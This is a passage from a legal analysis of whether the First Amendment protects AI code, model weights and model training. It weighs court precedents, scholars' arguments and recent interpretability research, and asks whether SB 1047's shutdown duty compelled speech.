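- Communication with someone who merely uses the program may or may not be protected. A program does not become speech just because a person has to click something before it does its work.
- Code that one programmer writes for another is covered. This includes object code as well as source code, because a skilled reader can learn something from either.

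Corley's posting fell into the last category, so his code was covered, but he still lost. The Second Circuit applied intermediate scrutiny, as the Sixth had proposed in *Junger*, and held that the Act met it. The ban applied to DeCSS only because the program could instruct a computer to decrypt a DVD, and that capability was not speech. The court upheld the order even though it also stopped programmers from reading the code on Corley's site.

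Both sides in the dispute over SB 1047 can cite *Corley*. It extended First Amendment coverage to object code, which the *Bernstein* panel had declined to do. But it also let the government stop a publisher from releasing code because of what other people could do with it, which is the kind of reason California gave for restricting dangerous AI models.

### Files for 3D-printed guns

The most recent appellate ruling concerns Defense Distributed, a Texas company that publishes computer files for 3D-printing guns. One set is for the Liberator, a plastic single-shot pistol with no serial number. In July 2018 New Jersey's attorney general ordered the company to stop publishing such files for use by state residents. Four months later the state made it a crime to give an unlicensed person in New Jersey digital instructions that "may be used to program" a 3D printer to make a gun or its parts. Defense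 Distributed and a gun rights group, the Second Amendment Foundation, argued that this was censorship.

After a long dispute over whether Texas or New Jersey courts should hear the case, a three-judge panel of the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for New Jersey, unanimously upheld the dismissal of the lawsuit on 12 February 2026. Krause, who wrote the opinion, accepted that the First Amendment can cover code but held that courts cannot assume it does, because all code has a function and some code does nothing but perform a function. Anyone seeking protection must therefore show that the particular use of code the law restricts communicates ideas. The First Amendment does not cover purely functional code "with no expressive purpose, use, or intent", so the government would not have to satisfy even intermediate scrutiny to restrict it.

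Krause told courts to consider whether the code is source code or object code, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, what the code is for, and what, if anything, it communicates. She did not think the comparison with a musical score worked, because a score has no purely functional use. She also noted that nobody has a First Amendment right to rob a bank, even though a robbery can teach others how to do it. She found a closer parallel in navigation charts, which courts have treated as products, like a compass, even though they convey information.

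The company had also argued that its files were protected simply because they were information. It relied on *Sorrell v. IMS Health*, a 2011 case in which the Supreme Court wrote that creating and disseminating information is speech. Krause answered that this remark was not part of the holding. The Supreme Court had struck down the law, which limited the sale of data about doctors' prescriptions, because the state was trying to suppress marketing messages it disliked. An argument that an AI model is protected as "information" would face the same objection.

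But Krause left open whether gun files are protected. The complaint listed many file types without explaining what most of them did or which ones the law banned. Some were plain text about federal gun laws, which the New Jersey statute did not restrict. The trial judge had invited the company to add details, and it had refused. The ruling therefore settles what a publisher of code has to show in the Third Circuit, but not whether these files, or any other particular kind, would meet that standard.

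Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) reported that the decision improved technology companies' chances of getting First Amendment protection for their code. This is true in a limited sense, because the Third Circuit had never before held that code could be covered. But compared with *Junger*, the decision makes it harder to rely on the argument that "code is speech", because litigants must prove case by case that their code is expressive.

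Defense Distributed (2026) has asked the US Supreme Court to hear the case, arguing that appeals courts now disagree about whether code that communicates something is covered by the First Amendment "without more". The claim has some basis, because Krause openly rejected part of the reasoning in *Junger*. New Jersey first declined to respond, but it filed its opposition on 25 November 2026 after the justices requested a response. At the start of December, the Supreme Court's docket for *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026) listed no decision on whether to take the case. If the justices take it, they could issue the first Supreme Court ruling on when code is speech.

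### Reno and Brown

Chamber of Progress relied instead on *Reno v. ACLU* (1997) and *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011). Both are Supreme Court decisions, so they carry more authority than the rulings on code, but neither is about code.

In *Reno*, the Court struck down parts of a federal law that made it a crime to send "indecent" material to minors over the internet or to display "patently offensive" material where they could see it. The government can regulate radio and television more strictly than print, but the Court refused to allow the same stricter regulation of the internet. It found that the law suppressed a great deal of speech that adults had a right to send and receive. The case concerned the text and images that people put online, so the Court did not have to decide whether the software that delivered them was also speech.

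*Reno* does help someone who publishes code online, once a court has accepted that the code is expression. Fletcher cited it in a footnote in *Bernstein* for the point that the government cannot justify keeping speech off the internet by arguing that the speaker could publish it elsewhere.

*Brown* concerned a California law that banned the sale or rental of violent video games to minors. The Court held that games are protected because, like books and films, they convey ideas through characters, plots and dialogue, and through the player's interaction with the game's world. The law applied to games because of the violence they depicted, so it was content-based and had to meet strict scrutiny. California failed that test, partly because the studies it cited did not show that violent games caused children to behave aggressively.

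An opponent of SB 1047 could fairly cite *Brown* to argue that a new medium gets the same protection as old ones, and that speculative evidence of harm will not satisfy strict scrutiny. But the justices protected what a player sees and does, and did not consider whether the program that runs a game is speech. *Brown* is therefore more relevant to a claim about an AI model's outputs than to one about the model itself. Neither law was a prior restraint of the kind at issue in *Bernstein*, because neither required anyone to get a licence before publishing.

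### What the rulings support

The cases give good support to a programmer who publishes source code for others to read. The Second and Sixth Circuits treated such code as speech, and Krause's test could lead to the same result. A law that made programmers ask an official for permission, without clear criteria or prompt court review, would be vulnerable for the reasons Fletcher gave, though her opinion is no longer binding.

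The cases give much less support to the broader claim that software is speech. Rinehart cited *Bernstein* and *Junger* for it, but the *Bernstein* panel expressly declined to say that about software in general, and *Junger* was about source code. Miers's phrase "constitutional right to code" is broader still. Corley had a First Amendment interest in his code, but a court could still order him to take it down.

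Challengers also won less often in these four cases than the slogan suggests. Only one appellate opinion struck down a restriction on code, and the Ninth Circuit withdrew it. *Junger* went back to the trial court, and the restrictions in *Corley* and *Defense Distributed* survived.

All four cases were about people who wanted to publish code or computer files. None involved a duty to test a product, protect it from theft or build in a way to shut it down, and such duties made up much of SB 1047. The cases also concerned programs and design files, not model weights, which are billions of numbers set by an automated process. A court would therefore have had to decide whether weights are enough like source code for these precedents to apply.

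## Are model weights a form of expression?

Since 2024, legal scholars have disagreed about how much it matters that nobody writes a model's weights as a programmer writes source code.

### A script, a program and a file of numbers

A developer needs three main kinds of file to make and use a language model: a training script, an inference program and a weights file, which holds little except numbers. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, Henderson and Lemley (2024) paraphrase a typical entry in plain English: the fifth matrix in the third layer should contain 0.1, then 1.2, and so on.

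| File | Who writes it | Who can read it | What it does when run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training script | Programmers | Anyone who knows the programming language | Makes a computer adjust the weights against data and save them |
| Inference program | Programmers | Anyone who knows the programming language | Makes a computer apply the weights to a prompt and produce an output |
| Weights file | Nobody directly: the computer running the training script produces it | Nobody by eye, though specialists can partly analyse it with software | Nothing alone: it needs an inference program |

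Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, printed the source code for a toy model beside a list of its weights. Anyone who knows a little Python can follow the code. The weights he printed were random, but he wrote that even a skilled engineer would find trained weights no easier to understand.

Chilson and Whitehair compared weights to object code, which most programmers also cannot read. But a compiler makes object code by translating what a programmer wrote, whereas training does not translate the training script into weights. The same script produces different weights if the developer changes the data, and nobody could predict the weights by reading the script. Henderson and Lemley drew the same contrast and concluded that, unlike object code, weights do not clearly reflect human authorship.

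Developers can often use the same inference program for several models. Most of what makes one model more capable than another is therefore in the weights file, whose values are set by training rather than written by a person.

### The case that weights carry no message

Salib and colleagues based their argument on the facts that humans do not write weights and cannot read them. As evidence that humans cannot read them, they noted that leading experts had needed months and a great deal of computing power even to begin to understand a medium-sized model. They argued that weights fail the test for expressive conduct from the flag-burning cases because nobody designs them to convey a particular message and anyone who looked at them would be unlikely to understand one.

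Salib and colleagues preferred to think of a general-purpose model as a tool. People can use it to compose or refine what they want to express, or for non-expressive tasks such as designing a protein. The First Amendment gives some protection to tools for expression, but less than it gives to speech. Salib and colleagues still accepted limits on AI regulation, agreeing that a law forbidding AI systems to criticise the government would be unconstitutional.

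Rozenshtein, one of the three, had made much of this case alone in April 2024, in response to a comment to NTIA. The groups behind the comment, led by the Center for Democracy & Technology and Mozilla, warned that export controls on weights might "unconstitutionally hinder scientific dialogue". Rozenshtein argued that code is speech only when people use it much as they use language or musical notation, and this use outweighs what the code makes a machine do. He placed weights well outside that category because people distribute them mainly so that computers can run them.

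The Second Circuit extended First Amendment coverage to object code in *Corley* because a skilled reader can learn something from it. Rozenshtein therefore went too far in writing, as a supporting point, that courts had avoided repeating Judge Patel's view in *Bernstein* that object code is expression. He needs to claim that even specialists cannot learn anything from weights, not just that most people find them unreadable.

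In *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), Alex Mark argued for protecting some parts of an AI system and not others. He wrote the paper in a mentored project for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety non-profit, which called it a starting point. He thought the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms for training and running a model, because engineers write, discuss and refine them in a readable language. He thought weights were closer to object code, because engineers do not discuss them one number at a time. He compared an AI system to a skyscraper, whose architecture can be expressive even though its lift shafts and foundations are not.

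In a conference presentation, *Securing the Weights*, Trevino and Nikolich (2026) likewise concluded that sharing weights is conduct because people do not use them to communicate with one another. All these arguments depend partly on how weights are made, whether anyone can read them, or both.

### The case that a language model is made of speech

The fullest reply came in July 2024 from Michel Paradis, a lawyer who also teaches at Columbia Law School. In *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (Paradis, 2024), he limited his argument to models trained on language and assumed that a model of protein folding or the game of Go would get whatever protection scientific data gets.

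Paradis began by separating algorithms from data. The inference program is a set of instructions, and the weights are the data it works on. In a language model, the weights encode a statistical representation of a huge body of text, and that text is speech. People also decide which text to include and how much each part should count, so that the model represents the world the way they want. Parts of Paradis's doctoral thesis dealt with this work.

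Paradis compared choosing a model's training texts to editing. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about social media, a majority of the Supreme Court wrote that presenting a curated collection of other people's speech is expressive, even if algorithms do the curating. If the texts are speech and choosing them is expressive, Paradis argued, the model should receive at least as much protection as the texts and their selection. He challenged his opponents to explain at what point speech loses its protection when it is encoded into a model.

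To show that models contain ideas, he imagined training one model only on Fox News transcripts and another only on MSNBC transcripts. The two would give very different answers. He also pointed to China, where officials audit a model's training data and replies to make sure it expresses approved views. Such censorship would make little sense if models expressed nothing.

Corbin Barthold of TechFreedom, a think tank that generally opposes regulation of technology, made a related argument in *AI + 1A* (2026). He was mainly defending a model's outputs, but part of his reasoning extends to the model itself. He wrote that a developer makes editorial choices when it selects training data, sets the aims of later training and builds guardrails. He argued that if a government cannot dictate those choices directly, it should not be able to do so by calling them conduct.

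Paradis and Mark draw nearly the same line between an AI system's algorithms and its weights, but they disagree about which should get more protection. Mark favors the algorithms because people read them, while Paradis favors the weights because they represent speech. Paradis's view has the awkward result that the government would have more freedom to restrict a generic program that anyone could rewrite than to restrict the file that gives a dangerous model its abilities.

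Henderson and Lemley describe weights as in effect the "procedure" that turns inputs into outputs. Rozenshtein considered whether the First Amendment might protect weights as scientific data, since the raw output of a seismograph or a DNA sequencer is just as hard to read. He replied that people use weights mainly to make a computer perform a task, rather than to describe something. This seems right for the weights of a commercial model, but it is less convincing when someone publishes weights for others to study.

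### Does expression need an author?

A work can be protected even if a human did not compose every part of it. Barthold gives the example of a photographer, who points the camera and leaves most of the image-making to it. Jackson Pollock did not know exactly where his paint would land. In *Hurley* (1995), the Supreme Court protected the organisers of a Boston parade even though they let almost everyone who wanted to march take part and did not edit the groups' messages.

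*Hurley* also weakens the test that Salib and colleagues used. The justices wrote that protection cannot depend on a "particularized message", because then it would not cover Pollock's paintings. Courts look for a particular message when someone claims that an ordinary act, such as burning a flag, was speech, but not when the case is about a painting or a book. Salib and colleagues therefore assumed part of what they needed to prove, namely that publishing weights is more like burning a flag than publishing a book.

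Still, the audience in each of these examples can perceive what someone made or selected. People along the route see the parade, and social media users read the posts in their feeds. Someone who downloads a weights file sees neither the training texts nor the developer's selection from them. The slant of the imaginary Fox News model would show only when someone ran it. The editorial argument so far supports protection for outputs more directly than for weights.

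The answer also depends on how much the developer edited the training data. Paradis drew an analogy with copyright law, which can protect an original selection of other people's works. But Henderson and Lemley doubted that most training datasets would qualify. Developers mostly collect and filter text automatically, often starting from Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. Taking everything available on the internet is not a creative choice. Henderson and Lemley added that the First Amendment may require a different degree of human control than copyright does, so their doubts weaken Paradis's analogy without refuting his conclusion.

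Some models would have a much better claim to being expression than others. Henderson and Lemley cite researchers who trained models to take particular political viewpoints, using datasets built for the purpose. If a party or a church published such a model to spread its views, it could say fairly precisely what it meant. The developer of a general-purpose model would find that harder. Salib and colleagues observe that ChatGPT might call Paul the best Beatle even if everyone at OpenAI disagreed.

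Developers often state their values most clearly in a document separate from the model weights. Anthropic publishes a "constitution" for its Claude models and reports that it "directly shapes" their behaviour. An article in Lawfare described such a constitution as both a statement of a company's values and a way of controlling a model, and urged free speech scholars to study it. A company has a strong claim that such a document is speech, because people wrote it for other people to read, but a limit on releasing weights would not stop the company from publishing it.

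A developer that relied on Paradis's theory might also weaken its position in copyright cases. AI companies usually tell courts that their models reproduce training texts only in unusual cases, if at all. Henderson and Lemley noted that a company would undermine this defence by claiming that its weights were a compressed store of its own works. A company arguing that its weights encode the speech in its training data would face a similar problem, although it could answer that representing a text statistically is different from copying it.

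### Does expression need a reader?

Paradis argued more convincingly that a file can be expression even if people cannot read it in its raw form. Nobody can read the pits on a CD or the pulses in a fibre-optic cable, and an image file is meaningless without software to decode it, but the First Amendment still protects the song and the picture. Paradis conceded that language models transform their source material far more than these formats do, and that the models generally do not convey distinct ideas as a sentence does. But music often has no literal meaning either, and the Supreme Court has protected it.

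These comparisons show that a protected file can be unreadable, but not that weights are protected. Playing a CD, or the piano roll to which Patel compared object code, gives the listener a particular recording that someone made to be heard. Running a model does not produce a particular text, because the output depends on the prompt and may concern something the developer never considered. Henderson and Lemley note that models occasionally memorise passages from their training data. The CD comparison fits those passages, but developers work hard to prevent memorisation.

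Whether weights are a form of expression therefore depends on whether one person uses them to communicate something to another. Judge Krause's 2026 ruling on gun files supports this view, since it requires anyone claiming protection for code to show that the restricted use communicates ideas. Under that approach, readability is good evidence but not a requirement. If specialists can read part of a weights file, it is easier to believe that they might use it to exchange ideas.

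### What researchers could read by late 2026

Salib and colleagues wrote in June 2024 that no human could read model weights, and Rozenshtein thought that probably nobody ever would. Research on interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally, has since made the first claim too strong and the second doubtful.

Much of the recent work concerns neurons, the small units of calculation inside a network. The weights determine how strongly a given text activates a neuron and what the neuron then adds to the calculation. Researchers had long believed that most neurons responded to several unrelated concepts. In one famous example, a neuron in an image model responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Many researchers therefore stopped studying neurons directly and trained a second model to look for units that were easier to understand.

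In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a model's own neurons gave as sparse an account of its calculations as the units found by a second model, so the second model might be unnecessary. An account is sparse if only a few units matter at a time.

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire wrote in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and his colleagues could now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of weights. He had found almost no understandable neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an older image model. After ordinary improvements to the network's design, with the same size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. He presented his broader conclusion as a working hypothesis. A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*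 (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reported that short descriptions of neurons could predict when they would be active.

Shone and Dunlap, two researchers at Anthropic, reached similar conclusions in November in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026). They looked at what each neuron contributes to a model's output as well as what activates it. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. For example, one neuron in a Llama model adds the name "John" both in text about a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and in text about the author of the fourth Gospel. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented related concepts.

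Others were more cautious. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep active per token, or piece of text, to leave its predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose about twentyfold, so a reader of a large model has more to keep track of. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) praised Goodfire's work but noted that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether Goodfire's methods apply to those companies' unpublished designs.

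### How far legibility helps the speech claim

A developer could now call experts to testify that parts of a weights file can be understood, much as Bernstein relied on cryptographers. The government would probably call its own experts to describe how much remains unexplained.

The experts would also have to explain how they read the weights. Researchers can't recognise a concept by looking at the numbers, so they run the model on many texts, record which neurons become active, and often have another AI model draft descriptions. Rozenshtein allowed for this in 2024, when he wrote that people could not understand a model without running it or using "sophisticated computational analysis". The new research makes that analysis much more informative, but people still need to do it.

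Something can be readable without being a message. A geneticist can read parts of a DNA sequence, although nobody wrote it to tell her anything. Likewise, the "John" neuron arose because it helped the model predict text, not because a programmer put it there to make a point about the Gospels. If a court used the flag-burning test, interpretability would help a developer show that an audience could understand the weights, but not that anyone had intended to convey what the audience found.

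That could change if developers began to write parts of a model deliberately. Researchers can already edit some behaviours precisely, as Henderson and Lemley acknowledged, but training still determines most of a model's behaviour. A model would look much more like source code if engineers specified its circuits by hand and colleagues could follow their work.

Legibility can also help the government, because the better experts can say what each part of a model does, the easier it is to defend a restriction as aimed at function. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines models that other researchers had tried to make forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the methods tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and looking at neurons helped show how. A regulator could use such findings as evidence that a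 particular file enables people to do dangerous things.

### Weights as something researchers share

Interpretability research gives more support to a narrower argument that the Center for Democracy & Technology and Mozilla raised in 2024, which is that scientists exchange weights and learn from them. Shone and Dunlap, and also inneratom-ai, studied models whose developers had released the weights. Outsiders cannot do most of this work through a chatbot's website.

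Rozenshtein answered with an example from the legal scholar Orin Kerr. Handing someone a new padlock may be the best way to explain how it works. If that made the padlock speech, everything would be speech about itself, and the line between speech and conduct would disappear. This is a good answer to the claim that weights are speech simply because researchers can learn from them. Mailing a biologist a virus sample is not making a statement either, even though she learns a great deal from it.

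The argument against treating weights as expression is weaker when a researcher publishes them to make a specific point. Suppose she trains a small network, works out how it adds numbers, and releases the weights with notes so that colleagues can check her explanation. She is using the weights much as Bernstein used Snuffle, to state an idea precisely and let others test it. The factors Krause listed, including who is communicating with whom and how people use the code, would favour her.

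Rozenshtein also accepted an exception for weights released mainly as a protest, for instance against AI regulation. The First Amendment would then apply to the act of releasing them, though he thought the government could still restrict the release for an important reason unrelated to the protest. Neither exception would much help a company that publishes a large model so that customers can build products with it, although the company could add that researchers would also study the model.

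### Would protecting a model's outputs protect its weights?

Courts have not resolved whether a chatbot's outputs are speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued over the suicide of her son, who had become attached to a chatbot. The judge was "not prepared" at that early stage to hold that the outputs were speech, and the parties later settled. Lyons (2026), in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*, argued that many outputs are speech. Salib (2024) took the opposite view in a law review article, while acknowledging growing support for protection. Some scholars attribute outputs to a system's programmers, and others think existing law might allow an AI to have its own speech rights.

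Barthold argued that Americans have a right to receive information no matter who or what produced it, which would avoid the problem of who is speaking. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), for example, the Supreme Court protected people's right to receive communist propaganda from abroad. If users have a similar right to receive a model's answers, a law that kept the model from them could violate that right even if the weights expressed nothing.

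Barthold also recalled a Minnesota tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used in bulk, which the Supreme Court struck down in 1983. A government can suppress speech by controlling the materials used to produce it, even if those materials, like ink, are not speech. The comparison has limits, because Minnesota had singled out the press. Newspapers must still pay taxes that apply to businesses generally, and Barthold accepted that states may regulate an AI company's cybersecurity, data practices and energy use.

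Protecting a model's outputs would indirectly give its weights some protection, but it would not make the weights speech. Trevino and Nikolich noted that legal scholars can defend listeners' rights to outputs while treating the components that produce them as functional. Rozenshtein made the same distinction with a video game. He did not regard the game's object code as speech, but he argued that the government could not ban the game's sale because people have a right to play it.

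He added that most people use models on a company's servers and do not need the weights. That answer is strongest when a rule limits open release but leaves the hosted service alone. It is weaker for people who want to modify a model, keep their prompts private, or write something that the company's rules forbid. It also does not cover a ban on offering the model at all, which SB 1047 would have imposed where a model still posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

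Indirect protection would extend only as far as the speech it served. Scientific American's *Does the First Amendment Confer a ‘Right to Compute’?* contrasts computation that produces art with computation that steers a driverless car, which is not expressive even if writing the software was. A general-purpose model can do both kinds of work. One user can have it draft a satire while another uses the same weights to break into a computer network, which a right to read the satire would not protect.

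## Is training a model a form of expression?

A developer could still claim a right to train a model even if a court rejected its argument that the weights are speech. The two claims concern different acts, training and publishing, and a company may train a model without ever publishing its weights. The right to train is the more ambitious claim because it would protect a computation in a data centre before anyone had a model to run or share.

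### Villasenor's argument and Rinehart's use of it

The argument goes back to John Villasenor, who teaches engineering, law and public policy at UCLA. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of AI, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asking governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. Villasenor replied the next month in *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems*, published by Brookings. He wrote mostly about enforcement, foreign competition and delayed benefits, and gave the First Amendment one short paragraph.

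In that paragraph he made the argument that Rinehart later quoted. He started from the right to receive information, including information from the internet, and argued for a right to train a large model on lawfully gathered data. He did not explain the step from receiving information to computing with it, and a right to read a million web pages does not obviously include a right to run any calculation on them.

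Villasenor raised a different and better argument that September in Scientific American, where he imagined a government ban on training or using models above a certain size. Supporters would say the ban targeted computation and affected artists only incidentally. Opponents could answer that people use generative AI largely to make prose, pictures, music and video, so a cap on computation would in practice limit how much of these they could make. The opponents' argument depends on a model's output rather than its training data. Villasenor did not choose between the two sides.

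In *Would It Even Be Constitutional to Pause AI?*, Rinehart (2024) thought the precedents "might restrict" a pause, but that the president or Congress still had ways to attempt one, probably through new legislation. Two months later, he reused much of the passage to argue less cautiously against SB 1047.

In both articles he followed Villasenor's sentence about data with *Bernstein* and *Junger*, as if those cases had partly tested the same idea, but they had not. Bernstein and Junger wanted to publish source code they had written, and neither claimed a right to use a dataset or run a long computation.

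### Making speech as well as distributing it

The rulings that would have helped Rinehart and Villasenor most are about recording, and neither cited any. Illinois once made it a crime to record any conversation without the participants' consent, even in public. The ACLU wanted to openly record police officers working in streets and parks, and the state's attorney argued that the First Amendment did not protect such recording at all. The Seventh Circuit disagreed in *ACLU v. Alvarez* (2012). The court reasoned that a right to publish a recording would mean little if the state could ban making it, just as a ban on taking notes at a public event would restrict reports later based on them.

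The judges quoted an earlier case about tattooing, in which the Ninth Circuit had refused to "disaggregate Picasso from his brushes and canvas". They also quoted the legal scholar Robert Post, who argued that a film projector is not speech, but a law requiring a licence to use one would raise a First Amendment issue because cinema depends on projectors. If such laws raised no First Amendment issue, a state could suppress speech by restricting an early step in producing it.

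A more recent decision, the Ninth Circuit's *Project Veritas v. Michael Schmidt* (2025), would bind federal judges in California. It was issued about three months after Newsom's veto. Project Veritas, a group of undercover journalists, had challenged an Oregon law that generally requires people to tell everyone in a conversation before recording it. Most of the 11 judges agreed that recording conversations to gather news is protected speech, but they upheld the law under intermediate scrutiny because it applied regardless of topic and left journalists other ways to investigate. Judge Mark Bennett agreed with the result but did not accept that the mechanical act of pressing a record button is always speech.

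A developer could build on these cases by arguing that a model's outputs are speech, that nobody can produce them without training a model, and that the state therefore may not restrict training at will. The argument works best if training resembles making a projector, because then the weights themselves don't have to be expression. It works less well if training has to resemble making a recording, because a journalist who records a conversation captures particular words that she may later publish, while a developer training a general-purpose model does not yet know what anyone will use it to write.

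The closest case to training on gathered data involved Clearview AI, which collected photographs from websites and social media and computed "faceprints", measurements that identify a face. Illinois requires companies to get people's consent before collecting such data. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Motion to Dismiss Denied in Class Action* (2022), Clearview argued that the photographs were public and that analysing them was protected speech. Federal district judge Sharon Johnson Coleman replied that the analysis also produced identifiers that were not public. She found that Clearview's process combined speech with conduct that was not speech. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Valentine's Day Order Gives No Love to Clearview AI's First Amendment Arguments* (2022) reported that she applied intermediate scrutiny and refused to dismiss the claims against the company.

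The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) took a similar position, even though it had backed Bernstein and still argues that code is speech. It accepted that the First Amendment covers the steps needed to produce speech, but thought courts should apply only intermediate scrutiny to limits on faceprinting.

Clearview's case shows the risk of relying on Villasenor's first argument, because the company's speech claim partly succeeded but did not get the lawsuit dismissed. The case does not rule out a right to train models, however. Illinois was protecting people's privacy, which was not SB 1047's purpose, and faceprints, unlike AI models, are not used to write essays or compose music.

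### Training as an industrial process

The main reply to the right-to-train argument is that training is an industrial computation. In *Governing AI R&D*, a study of how US law might limit dangerous AI, Mark and Scher (2025) agreed with Mark's other paper that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, but wrote that developing a language model "is not an expressive endeavor". On this view, a researcher may publish a training script and explain it at a conference, but running the script on thousands of chips is a separate act that the state can regulate more freely.

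A trained model may also have no audience. A company can train a model to test a new method and then delete the model, or use it only internally. SB 1047 defined covered models by computing power and cost, so it would have covered a large enough protein-design model on the same terms as a chatbot. The recording cases offer little support to the developer of such a model, because they protect the making of something that people may later publish or broadcast.

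The scale of training does not determine whether it is expression. A feature film can cost as much as training a covered model, and printing a newspaper is also an industrial process. Filmmakers and newspapers have First Amendment rights, but they must also obey ordinary safety rules. The Seventh Circuit acknowledged this in *Alvarez*, citing *Branzburg v. Hayes* (1972), in which the Supreme Court held that the press has no special immunity from general laws.

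An opponent of SB 1047 could answer that the bill was not a general law, because it applied mainly to AI developers. But a rule about how a developer secures a training run is easier to defend than a rule that forbids the run. The right-to-train argument therefore depends heavily on what the bill required before training.

### What developers had to do before training

Section 22603(a) of the final bill contains these duties. Legislators later dropped the duty in the last row of the table, which comes from the 16 April 2024 version.

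| Duty | What it required | Did it limit what a developer could train, or only how? |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Reasonable protections against unauthorised access, misuse and unsafe modification, including by sophisticated attackers | Only how |
| Shutdown capability | The ability to promptly stop training, and to stop the model and any derivatives the developer controlled | Only how |
| Safety and security protocol | A written plan covering protections, tests and the conditions for a shutdown, which the developer had to follow, review every year and publish in redacted form | Mainly how, though the plan had to address the duty to avoid "producing" a dangerous model |
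| Other reasonable care | Reasonable care to put in place other appropriate measures against unreasonable risks of critical harm | Mainly how, but open-ended |
| Refraining from training (April draft only) | Not starting to train while an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained | What |

The final list of duties named no subject that a model could not cover and no text that a developer could not use. The first two duties would have been the same for a model trained on Shakespeare and one trained on chemistry papers, except that the developer would have had to match its security to the model's risks.

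The other two duties are less clear. The protocol had to set out how the developer would meet its "duty to take reasonable care to avoid producing" a model that posed an unreasonable risk. An attorney general might have argued that, for an especially dangerous model, reasonable care meant leaving certain virology papers out of the training data or not training the model at all. Villasenor's argument would then have applied, because the state would have been telling a company not to learn from information it had lawfully gathered.

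However, other parts of the bill make that reading less likely. The open-ended duty required developers to take care in adopting protective measures, not to abandon a project. The ban on using or releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk had an exception for training and reasonable evaluation. Under the bill, a developer could therefore have trained a model, found it too dangerous to release and kept studying it. Its right to train would have been largely intact, although it could not have sold access to the model.

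The attorney general could also have asked a court for an injunction, which could conceivably have stopped a training run. Developers who broke these rules would have faced financial penalties only in cases of actual harm, theft or an imminent threat to public safety.

### The dropped ban on starting to train

Rinehart had a much stronger case against the version he criticised in May. In that version, the April draft, the California Legislature told developers to "refrain from initiating training of a covered model" if an unreasonable risk remained that a person, or the model itself, could use its hazardous capabilities to cause a critical harm. A capability was "hazardous" if it would enable a critical harm that would be significantly harder to cause without the model.

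The ban limited what a company could train but was much narrower than a moratorium. A developer did not need an official's permission to start training. It could claim an exemption if it could reasonably rule out that the model would have a hazardous capability or come close to one, for instance because the model would be less capable than one that had already qualified. Otherwise, it could try to reduce the risk with better security and other safeguards, since the ban applied only if an unreasonable risk "remains".

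Even so, a developer would have had to make this judgement before it had a model to test. A cautious company might have abandoned a project because of what the model might be able to do. That is close to the government-imposed limit on training that Villasenor had in mind. If the model was meant for writing, a court might have taken a speech claim against such a limit seriously.

In September Rinehart wrote that the requirements for covered models had not "substantially changed". But his list of those requirements no longer included the ban on starting to train, which had been the one most vulnerable to his argument.

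### Does a shutdown duty compel speech?

Rinehart relied on Villasenor to support his own objection to SB 1047's shutdown capability, or "killswitch". But Villasenor does not mention a killswitch in either of his articles, and a company that can stop a training run is still free to use its data.

A better argument for Rinehart's conclusion would rely on the rule against compelled speech. As a16z's *AI and the First Amendment* explains, the First Amendment limits laws that force people to speak as well as laws that stop them. If source code is speech, as the Sixth Circuit held in *Junger*, then a law that makes programmers write code arguably makes them speak. Apple made this argument in 2016, when the FBI obtained an order requiring it to write software to help unlock a dead gunman's iPhone. The government got into the phone another way and dropped the request, so no court ruled on Apple's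 First Amendment argument.

The argument fits SB 1047 poorly because the bill did not prescribe any code. It defined a "full shutdown" by its result, which was that training and the models under the developer's control stopped operating. A developer might have achieved much of this by cancelling jobs on its servers, withdrawing customers' access or cutting the power. The bill similarly required companies that rent out large computing clusters to be able to shut down the machines a customer was using. Programmers would probably have written some software to do these things reliably, but they could have chosen how to write it and would not have had to publish it.

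Shutdown software would also have had no human audience. In *Corley*, the Second Circuit treated instructions to a computer as outside the First Amendment, and in 2026 Judge Krause said the same of purely functional code. The bill did not require the comments that a programmer might add to a shutdown script for her colleagues.

Other safety rules pose an even harder problem for Rinehart's argument. Architects have to draw fire exits because building codes require them, and engineers have to design features that prevent reactor accidents because nuclear regulators require them. Mark and Scher use both examples, and they treat the functional parts of building plans as unprotected even though the plans communicate ideas among the people who work on them. If requiring a safety feature compelled speech whenever an engineer had to write something to build it, the same objection would apply to rules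 for lifts, aircraft and medical devices. Courts would need a reason to treat AI developers differently, and Rinehart did not offer one.

A compelled-code objection would be more persuasive if the state had told developers what their models must say, or had ordered them to write software expressing a view they rejected. The shutdown duty did neither, and it left each developer to describe in its own protocol when it would shut a model down. The April draft went further by letting a court order a full shutdown or the deletion of a model and its weights in response to harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Those powers could have stopped a model from producing output, but they would not have compelled anyone to speak.

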